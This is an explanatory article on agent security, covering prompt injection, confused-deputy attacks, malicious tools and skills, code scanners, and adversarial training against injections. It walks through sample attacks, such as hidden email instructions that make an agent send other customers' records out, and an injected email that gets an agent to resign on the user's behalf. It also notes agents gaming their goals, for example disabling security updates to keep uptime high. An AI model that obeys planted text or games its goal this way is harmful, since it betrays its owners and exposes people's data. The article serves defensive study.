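# Securing AI agents by preventing vulnerabilities and detecting misuse at runtime

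## What an AI agent is and how it can be misused

An AI agent is a large language model run by software that lets it use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. On its own, the language model only turns text into more text. In an agent, some of that text is a request to do something, such as query a database or send an email, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists coding, research, operating computers and talking with customers among the jobs that agents now do at scale.

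Access to a company's mailbox and customer database makes an AI agent useful, but it also makes the agent dangerous if someone misuses it. Securing an agent requires both prevention and runtime detection. Prevention is what defenders do before an attack to remove a flaw, make it harder to exploit or limit what an attacker gains from it. Runtime detection means recognising misuse from what a deployed agent reads, requests and does, early enough for someone to stop it.

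### The parts of an agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes security guidance, defines agent systems in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Such a system must have at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. Securing it requires examining five parts of the system.

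The **model** receives a prompt, which is one long text, and returns text. Its output varies, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

The **harness** is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. Usage varies, though. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic treats the words as synonyms. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent always tests the harness and model together, so a model that does well in one harness may not do well in another.

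**Tools** are the functions that the harness offers to the model. Some only fetch information, while others change things in the world. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, notes that such changes may be irreversible.

**Credentials** are the keys and tokens that the harness uses to gain access to a database or mail server. They limit how much damage the agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an organisation assigns to its agent.

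**Memory** is the information an agent keeps from one step or session to the next. It includes the text of the current run, and many agents also save notes and read them back in later sessions. Chu describes how a malicious document can corrupt these notes and affect an unrelated session weeks after the agent read it.

### One task, step by step

Consider a shop whose support agent reads 100,000 customer emails a day. It can look up customer records, issue small refunds and send replies. The shop is invented and its figures are illustrative. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for the money back. What happens next follows the five-step flow in OpenAI's *Function calling*, that company's guide for developers:

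1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools. Here it asks for the customer's record and supplies the order number.
3. The harness runs the look-up with its own database credential.
4. The harness adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
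5. The model returns a final answer or, as in this case, another tool call.

The second call is for a refund, and the harness repeats the loop. A third call sends the reply, and the run ends. The agent's trace is the ordered record of what it read, requested and did during the run. A trace can contain false statements. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the only proof is a reservation in the airline's database.

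The model in this example has no direct access to the shop's database. It sends requests to the harness, which carries them out. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code that can record or refuse it, which gives defenders much of their control over the agent. The weakness is in the first and fourth steps, where the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's words and the database's output as parts of one text.

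### Vulnerabilities and prompt injection

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not permitted. Agents have many of the same vulnerabilities as other software, because most of an agent is ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate outlines a case similar to the shop's. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and the system checks permissions only at start-up instead of at every request. An attacker who takes over the component inherits its outdated permissions and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A programmer can fix each of the flaws that allow this attack.

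Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that leads the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Specialists often call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from commands that a user types directly into the prompt. A hijacked agent is one that is carrying out an attacker's instructions with its owner's permissions. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to an old fault in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally have to merge the two into a single input, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in what looks like an ordinary email, file or web page.

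Chu describes the same fault as a failure to rank instructions by their source. An agent should give the most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and the least to its environment, meaning whatever tools and outside sources return. In practice, most agents treat text from the environment as if it had authority. Telling the model to ignore all requests in incoming mail would not help the shop, because its agent exists to act on those requests. The agent has to grant a customer's request for a refund but ignore the same customer's instruction to open someone else's file, even though both arrive in plain English in the same message. This is one reason prompt injection has no complete fix yet.

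Now suppose that ten of the day's 100,000 emails carry hidden instructions to send another customer's records to an outside address. The harness places such an email in the prompt. If the injection works, the model returns a call to look up the other customer, and the harness runs it because the agent's credential covers every customer. The model then returns a call to send a reply containing the record to the attacker's address. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and the agent makes both kinds of call many thousands of times a day. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy": someone with few privileges gets a trusted program with many privileges to act on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that this delays detection, because the logs show actions taken under a trusted identity and therefore look legitimate.

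### Three kinds of misuse

Misuse means harmful use of an agent's powers, and an outside attacker is only one possible source of it.

*An outsider hijacks the agent.* The attacker can do this through email, as in the example of the ten emails, or by tampering with a tool, a software package or the model itself before the agent's owner installs it. NIST lists models with deliberately planted backdoors as a separate risk, but the result for the owner is much the same, because the agent ends up serving somebody else.

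*An authorised user uses the agent to cause harm.* The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing in the system checks whether this employee may order the deletion. In the shop, a member of staff could similarly ask the support agent for a former partner's new address.

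*The agent exceeds its task without anyone telling it to.* The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. A support agent told to close complaints quickly might similarly refund people who are owed nothing, because a refund ends the conversation. NIST also counts the behaviour of "uncompromised models" as a security risk in its own right.

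These categories overlap. The insider with the firewall logs has a legitimate account but no authority over the logs, and so resembles an outsider who exploits a confused deputy. The categories are still useful because the evidence for each appears in a different place. A hijacking leaves hostile text somewhere in what the agent read. When a member of staff misuses the agent, the harmful request is among the instructions from its legitimate users, so a filter on incoming mail will miss it. When an agent exceeds its task, there may be no hostile text, only actions that do not fit the task.

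### Prevention, detection and response

Computer security has long divided its work into stopping attacks, detecting them and dealing with them. NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, sets out this division as six functions. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop.

| Function | What the organisation does | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets and monitors its strategy and policy on cyber risk | Names the person who answers for the agent |
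| Identify | Works out its current risks | Lists the agent's tools and credentials, and the routes by which strangers' text reaches it |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Repairs flaws and narrows the agent's access |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Notices a reply that carries one customer's record to a stranger |
| Respond | Acts on an incident it has detected | Pauses the agent and revokes its credentials |
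| Recover | Restores what the incident affected | Brings back a clean agent and reverses wrongful refunds |

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to handling incidents, divides this list into two groups. Govern, Identify and Protect prevent some incidents, prepare the organisation for others and reduce their impact. Detect, Respond and Recover find incidents, contain them and repair the damage. Narrowing an agent's access belongs to the first group because the shop does it in advance, even though it doesn't stop attacks.

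Their definition of an incident, which comes from US federal law, covers any occurrence that unlawfully endangers information or a system, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. This includes all three kinds of misuse, even by a staff member with a valid login. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an incident from an adverse event, which is any event with a negative consequence. It often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse event signals an incident, so in the shop's case somebody has to look at the odd reply and decide which it was.

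The guide calls another incident "inevitable" because organisations have no direct control over what their adversaries try. It adds that incidents were relatively rare in 2012, when the previous edition came out, and that most organisations then recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single success doesn't show that a model is easy to hijack, and success rates differed sharply between models. But an agent that reads mail from anyone gives attackers as many tries as they want. In older NIST tests on a model from October 2024, repeating each of five attacks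 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Tailoring attacks to the model had a larger effect. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best one that testers designed for that model worked 81% of the time. These rates will differ for newer models, but attackers can still retry and adapt.

Attacks on agents also happen outside contests. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against agents.

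Suppose, for illustration, that the shop receives ten hostile emails a day and its defences stop 99% of them. Of the 3,650 hostile emails it receives in a year, 36 or 37 would succeed, and each could expose a customer's records to a stranger. Defences that let through a tenth as many would still miss three or four a year. The shop would not learn of the successful attacks from its preventive measures, because those measures missed them.

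The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that, until security methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and should put containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The shop's agent goes beyond that advice because it can open any customer's record.

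## Finding and fixing flaws, and why most tools do this

Security teams remove flaws from agents much as they do from other software. They first list the agents in use, because they can't audit an agent they don't know about. Then they audit the code of each harness, scan whatever the agents load from outside, attack the whole system in tests, patch the flaws they find and test again.

### Listing the agents in use

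The shop knows about its support agent because it built it, but it may not know that someone in accounts has installed a coding agent on a laptop and given it the database password. Asking staff won't uncover every such agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. It also cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. The same vendor estimates that security teams can see roughly a third of their organisation's AI.

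Each entry in the list needs more than a name. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", based on the parts lists that software companies keep for their products. It covers the model, the prompts and the connected tool servers as well as the code, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The shop would add the agent's credentials and the person responsible for it.

To find the unapproved agents, Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows laptops every hour. An agent on a laptop typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does plenty of harmless software, including installers and code editors. The program therefore also checks whether the connection leads to a language-model service, using a catalogue of 184 entries, and looks for the settings and installed files of 39 known AI tools.

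Agent Detector was tested on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, and everything was run five times. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler detectors that used only behavioural data flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught every agent in most of the runs.

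That result overstates how well the program works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had changed two of its rules after watching it fail on these same workloads, and their scans began seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was freshest. In a separate experiment, they ran scans at 40 random moments while an agent worked on and off, and the program reported it 15 times. It also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue. Agents that run in the cloud leave no evidence on the laptop, so an organisation has to look for them in other records, such as invoices and the list of credentials it has issued.

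### Auditing the harness

Once the shop has its list, it can examine the code it controls, usually with a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of flaws in a harness. The harness may run a new tool's set-up script before checking whether the tool has permission, or lose the model's refusal while converting its reply into a tool call. In both cases, the agent is unsafe even if the model behaves perfectly.

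Their study measured how many such flaws existing analysers find. It used OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that runs with all their privileges. OpenClaw's repository published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them. They wrote new rules from the 229 published before April, finalised those rules, and only then collected the 217 later ones for testing.

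Two established analysers missed most of the 217 later flaws when using their standard security rules. Semgrep Pro, with about 2,815 rules, flagged 47 (21.7%), and CodeQL, with 104 queries, flagged 30 (13.8%). Together they flagged 31.3%. Adding 47 rules written for agents raised Semgrep's share to 66.8%, and adding 30 queries raised CodeQL's to 75.1%, without changes to either engine. The standard rules describe mistakes that are common in web applications, whereas an agent's harness loads skills, opens command shells and fetches addresses supplied by a model. Of the 15 flaws in which a harness followed a file shortcut to somewhere it should not go, Semgrep caught none with its standard rules and 13 with the new ones.

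The scoring was generous, though, because an analyser got credit for finding a flaw if it raised any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw, even if the alarm concerned something else. A rule set that raises more alarms will therefore score better partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues also ran the expanded rules on all of OpenClaw's current code, about 16,400 files, and got 3,473 alarms from Semgrep and 3,756 from CodeQL. They checked 25 alarms from each tool by hand, and only six of the 50 matched the flaw that the rule described. At that rate, the shop's engineers would have to read about eight alarms to find each real one.

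The six came from six narrow rules, and the rules that fired most often contributed none. A team with little time should start with the narrow rules.

More rules won't catch every flaw, because some are invisible in the code. If a harness keeps a list of forbidden network addresses and one is missing, the code looks the same as correct code. The best configuration caught half of the flaws of this kind. Some missing ownership checks are similarly hard to see. The shop's look-up tool may check that the agent has logged in to the database but not that the record belongs to the customer who wrote the email. An analyser cannot detect this flaw unless someone has written the policy down in a form it can check.

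The study covers one agent and only its previously disclosed flaws, but it suggests that a clean report from a general-purpose analyser is weak evidence that a harness is safe.

### Scanning tools, tool servers and skills

Much of what an agent runs comes from strangers. This includes MCP servers and skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills. A malicious one can do harm through its code, like any malware, or through its text, because the harness puts tool descriptions into the prompt. In one incident Chu describes, a compromised MCP server for sending email silently added a blind-copy recipient to outgoing messages. In the shop, this would send the attacker a copy of every reply.

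In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on Ox Security's scan of 542,207 open-source components between July and October. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or instructions hidden in a tool's description, and 16% ran code when someone installed or imported them. Among flagged skills, those shares were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions telling agents to send data out. The article does not give the number of flagged components, so these figures do not show how common malicious components are, and they come from a company that sells security products. Still, they suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code will miss much of the problem, especially in skills.

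Ox's findings on ownership matter just as much to anyone who has to approve a tool. Ox could identify the owner of the source code for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. It also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can verify the code. It reports that 82% were malicious from the first version it saw, which can only refer to the servers it flagged. Reviewers can't catch these by checking what has changed since the last safe version, because there wasn't one.

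*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six scanners detect malicious tools from their code. The test set contained 1,300 purpose-built malicious tools covering 13 harmful behaviours, 5,727 real tools with malicious code hidden in them, and 1,147 harmless projects from public marketplaces. Three scanners were general-purpose: VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and the code checkers Bandit and Semgrep. The other three use language models to look for malicious agent tools. The results below are averaged over the 13 behaviours.

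| Scanner | Purpose-built malicious tools missed | Hidden malicious code missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Almost 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six together | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Using all six scanners and acting on any alarm misses the fewest malicious tools but also flags two in three harmless projects. Hu and colleagues report 81% accuracy for the combination, but because 86% of their samples were malicious, a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%. Real marketplaces contain mostly harmless tools, and a team that vetted 100 harmless tools this way would have about 66 false alarms to investigate.

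Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners each flagged about 37% of the tools with malicious code hidden inside, but also almost the same share of harmless projects. On those figures, an alarm from either scanner is very weak evidence that a real tool hides malicious code. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues counted harmless code by project but malicious code by tool. They also checked 200 of the flagged harmless tools by hand and found nothing explicitly malicious, so those alarms do seem to be false.

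Cisco's scanner is more useful than you would expect from its average. It flagged only seven harmless projects, and it caught between 93% and 99% of the purpose-built tools that sent the agent's data out, uploaded local files, misused credentials or downloaded programs. It did worse when the same code was inside a real tool, and it missed at least 91% of the purpose-built tools in each of the other nine categories. The shop could reasonably let such a scanner block tools automatically, as long as nobody treats a pass as approval. A language model wrote all of the malicious code in this study, so scanners may do better or worse on code written by criminals.

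Scanning, however good, also misses tools that some agents can find and install while they work, after the security team has finished its checks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, notes that existing supply-chain defences target particular static files, and it found little direct evidence that any preventive measure works against exposure at runtime. The shop's simplest answer is to forbid its agent to install anything.

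### Testing, patching and testing again

An audit examines the harness and a scan examines the tools, but an attack may depend on how the harness, tools and model interact. Testers therefore run the whole agent and try to hijack it. They can check, for instance, whether hidden instructions in an email lead this model, in this harness, to look up another customer's record.

The value of a test depends on the attacks it includes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated search to produce the hostile text. Evaluations of defences still relied mainly on text written by people. Doing well in such an evaluation does not show how a defence would fare against automated search. The results can differ widely, as they did between existing and tailored attacks in NIST's older tests.

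Wang and colleagues point out that most existing tests spell out the whole task in the user's request, so the agent doesn't need to act on anything it reads later. A defence that makes the agent ignore all outside text does very well on these tests but would be useless in the shop. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chu surveyed covers attacks that persist from one session to another, for example through the agent's saved notes. The shop would have to write such tests itself, using its own emails and tools.

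Patching is simple when the flaw is in the shop's own code. A programmer moves the permission check ahead of the action, or adds the missing comparison between the customer and the record. If the flaw is in somebody else's tool, the shop can install a corrected version, remove the tool or restrict what it can reach. It can't patch a server that runs on the publisher's machines. No such patch exists for prompt injection, since developers can train a model to resist it but can't eliminate it.

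The shop then tests again, because a fix may be incomplete, as when someone adds one missing address to a list that lacked three. New flaws also keep appearing. At OpenClaw's rate of nearly six advisories a day, a yearly audit would be out of date within a week. The shop also needs to test again when it switches to a new model, even if no code has changed.

### Why so many tools look for flaws

Tools that find and fix flaws are attractive to build and sell for several reasons. These reasons are inferred from the tools and studies, since nobody seems to have asked vendors or buyers.

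One reason most tools find and fix flaws is that the methods already existed. VirusTotal, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL were all in use before today's agents, and Zhang and colleagues needed only 77 new rules and queries to adapt two of them. They drew up their categories of flaw with STRIDE, an established checklist of threats to software. There were also existing buyers. Companies that develop software often have staff who run scanners and deal with the alarms, and a scanner for agents fits into their routine. *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026), a market overview from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, follows that routine by sorting open-source and commercial products by stage of the development and operations cycle. OWASP keeps a separate overview for products that test AI systems by attacking them.

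The results are also easy to count. Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw's advisories as a list of known flaws and reported that an analyser found 47 of 217. A security manager can likewise report how many flaws the team found last quarter and how many it fixed. There is no equivalent list of all the hijackings an organisation has suffered. If a runtime detector raises no alarm for three months, the manager cannot tell whether nobody attacked the agent or the detector missed an attack.

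Code scanners also need no live data. Hu and colleagues could test theirs on thousands of tools from public marketplaces, and Zhang and colleagues could go back to old versions of the code, without access to anybody's customers. Detecting misuse at runtime requires traces, and the shop can't hand its traces to a vendor because they are full of names, addresses and complaints. Studying running systems is also slower. Canale and Soulis tested only 12 agents and nine harmless workloads on one machine, although they only had to recognise that an agent was present, which is much easier than recognising misuse. Their results changed when the timing of a scan shifted by a second or so. Researchers face the same difficulties. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, observe that many attacks need only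 access to a model, while a fair test of a defence needs a complete agent with tools and an environment.

The lack of baselines is probably the hardest obstacle. A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour so that a detector can compare later behaviour with it. The rough equivalent for code is the rules of good programming, which are much the same everywhere, but an agent's normal behaviour depends on its job. Sending thousands of emails a day is normal for the shop's support agent but would be alarming for a coding agent. Normal behaviour also changes with the season and with every new model. Chu notes that monitoring for gradual changes requires baselines kept across sessions, which current frameworks for deploying agents do not provide. A vendor can sell the same code rules to every customer, but it would have to build a baseline with each customer.

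### Whether most tools really fix flaws

These reasons make it plausible that most tools focus on fixing flaws, but the direct evidence is mixed. Surveys of published research are the closest thing to a count.

Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 47 dealt with finding vulnerabilities and attacks and 12 with defences, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. This shows that researchers publish more attacks than defences, but it doesn't prove that the field neglects detection, because papers that describe attacks don't fix flaws either. Wang and colleagues found no such gap in the narrower literature on prompt injection, with 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences. The ratio evidently depends on which papers a reviewer includes.

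Detection may even be the more studied kind of defence. Of the 17 defence studies that Hossain and colleagues count, 12 focus on detection and five purely on reducing harm. But most of this detection screens incoming text. Of the ten mechanisms they compare, six examine what the model receives and only one works at runtime on the agent as a whole. They describe runtime monitoring as at an early stage, with little experimental evidence.

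Chu sorts defences into 15 classes, few of which involve repairing flaws. Code signing and the bill of materials help a team reject a bad component before using it. Prompt-injection detection, collusion detection and behavioural monitoring look for attacks in progress. Most of the remaining classes harden the model or restrict what the agent can reach. Most of the list is therefore prevention, mainly through limits on the agent.

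Runtime defences are also fairly common in the literature. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several, including LlamaFirewall, Task Shield and DRIFT, which check an agent's reasoning, plans or tool calls, and AgentArmor, which checks the agent's traces against a policy. Companies can install some runtime defences as software. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Chu mentions, enforces permissions while the agent runs. Agent Detector, new in 2026, checks laptops in everyday use for unapproved agents, but not for misuse. For tools that agents acquire at runtime, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* found more support from proposals for detection and attribution than from tested preventive controls, the reverse of the usual claim.

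The claim that most tools fix flaws is a reasonable impression of the market, but it is not based on a count of products. Chu says the survey's defence papers are not a list of what industry has deployed. Someone could count the products in OWASP's overview by stage, but that would not show how many organisations use each one, and nobody appears to have published that figure.

The evidence about what organisations do is somewhat better. Chu cites AgentIndex, a study of how organisations govern their agents, which found that fewer than 20% of the company deployments it surveyed had any monitoring of behaviour across sessions. Most of the others would have had trouble noticing an agent whose behaviour changed slowly over several weeks, though the finding doesn't show that they were fixing flaws instead.

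## Flaws that can be reduced but not removed

The shop's audits and tests reveal three kinds of flaws. The shop can patch some itself. Others have no known fix that would stop the attack whatever the attacker tries, so defenders can only make successful attacks rarer. The rest have a fix, but somebody else has to make it.

An ordinary bug can look like a weakness in the AI. Constantin describes one that the security company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, the browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude operate web pages. The extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's email. Anthropic can add the missing check without changing the model, but users can't add it themselves. In the meantime, they can remove the extension or at least leave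 off the setting that lets it act without asking. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, and as critical when that setting is on.

The shop's own list might look like this:

| Flaw | Is there a complete fix? | Who can make it | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look-up tool doesn't check whose record it returns | Yes | The shop | Add the check |
| A package has a known bug | Yes, once a corrected version is out | The package's maintainers | Install the correction |
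| The model follows instructions hidden in emails | None known | The model's developer can make it rarer | Choose a more resistant model and limit the agent's access |
| The model's weights contain a backdoor | None known, short of changing models | The model's developer | Choose the supplier carefully and limit the agent's access |
| A tool on its publisher's server turns malicious | Yes | The publisher | Run its own copy or drop the tool |
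| A new version of a package contains malware | Yes, once somebody notices | The maintainers or the package registry | Wait before installing new versions |

One attack can depend on several of these flaws. The ten hostile emails work because the model follows the hidden text and the look-up tool returns any customer's record. Fixing the tool doesn't stop the injection, but it keeps the attacker from stealing other customers' records. So when a test attack succeeds, the shop should check each step for a flaw it can patch.

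### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a database attack that programmers know how to stop. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance leads engineers to expect a similar remedy. The NCSC published the piece in December 2025.

Programs give commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing its number. A careless programmer might have the website paste the customer's text into a command and send it to the database. If an attacker types SQL instead of a number, the database runs it, and the attacker may be able to copy or change everything in the database.

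The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a blank where the order number belongs and passes the customer's text to the database separately, as the value for that blank. The database then treats the text only as something to search for, never as a command, no matter what the attacker writes.

A language model has no such blank. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a single sequence that contains both the shop's instructions and the customer's email. The harness can label the email as data, but the label is only more input, and nothing forces the model to act on it. David C makes the same objection to research on detecting injections, marking data and training models to put instructions first. All of these impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make internally.

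David C therefore prefers to think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because no check inside it can do this reliably. The model's owner should reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage one can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also distrusts any product whose seller claims that it stops prompt injection, and filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

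Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attack peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now putting agents into their products, but agents have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection.

### Whether a fix is impossible

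David C mostly hedges, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and that this describes "current" models, but once says flatly that "the risk can't be mitigated". The argument supports only the cautious version. The remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to today's models because it relies on a database engine that handles commands and values differently, but this doesn't rule out building a model that does the same.

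The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. A developer could mark every token with its source, in a form that no email could imitate. David C mentions a similar feature of ARM processors, which tags memory by its purpose. But the processor enforces its tags, whereas a model would have to learn from examples how much the markers matter, and learned behaviour tends to have exceptions. Proving a fix impossible would require ruling out every design that might make the markers as reliable as the processor's tags, and David C doesn't attempt that.

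The agent's job is probably the harder obstacle. A database never has to follow instructions in an order number, but the support agent has to act on some of what customers write, and it can't decide which requests to grant just from knowing who wrote them. Human staff know they are talking to a customer, and some still believe a false story about a lost parcel. Separating instructions from data would stop an email that poses as the shop's own instructions, but it would help much less when a customer tells a plausible lie.

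OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the same comparison with scams and describes prompt injection as unlikely ever to be fully solved. This is an informed forecast from a company that would benefit from a fix, but it isn't a proof. The evidence supports the narrower claim that no complete fix exists for current models and that nobody has shown how to make one. The shop would be unwise to wait for one. It can still get firm guarantees about the agent as a whole, because ordinary code outside the model can refuse a forbidden tool call every time. These limits restrict what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking.

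### Training a model against attacks

Developers can make injections fail more often by finding attacks that work and training the model to ignore them. OpenAI does this for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, in a repeating loop:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to act as the attacker. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success.
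2. The attacker drafts an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full trace, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times before it settles on a final version.
3. OpenAI trains the agent on the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed, and releases the new version to users.
4. Engineers also use the traces to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. If they see outsiders using a new technique, they feed it into the loop.

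In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the task and resigned on the user's behalf instead.

The loop gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning and may have less computing power. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that appeared in neither OpenAI's human testing nor outside reports. But OpenAI published no success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the agent improved.

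A loop like this may also produce thousands of attacks that are essentially the same. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns more from an attacker that succeeds more often. It ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

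He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy recorded correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it acts on its own and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks not seen in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

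| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671), so those two rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The evidence against the larger collection comes mainly from the first row. The study does show that two thirds more successful attacks didn't reliably produce a better defence.

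The absolute numbers also come from known weak spots rather than everyday use. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues suspect that the generators repeated themselves. A generator that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn its reward by using it everywhere. Both generators had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

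To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to a small "dictionary" of techniques, and a second model scored how well it explained unseen attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's attacks against Qwen3-4B, and it stalled or fell after the early rounds for PISmith's.

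PIPETTE adds a reward for new techniques. If *E* is the score that the current dictionary gives to an attack, a successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − *E* and a failed one earns no bonus. Rewording a familiar trick gives an *E* near 1 and so almost no bonus. PIPETTE's dictionary reached about 0.60 on the unseen attacks for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. These scores depend on the language model that assigns them, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has yet compared the model's judgements with those of people.

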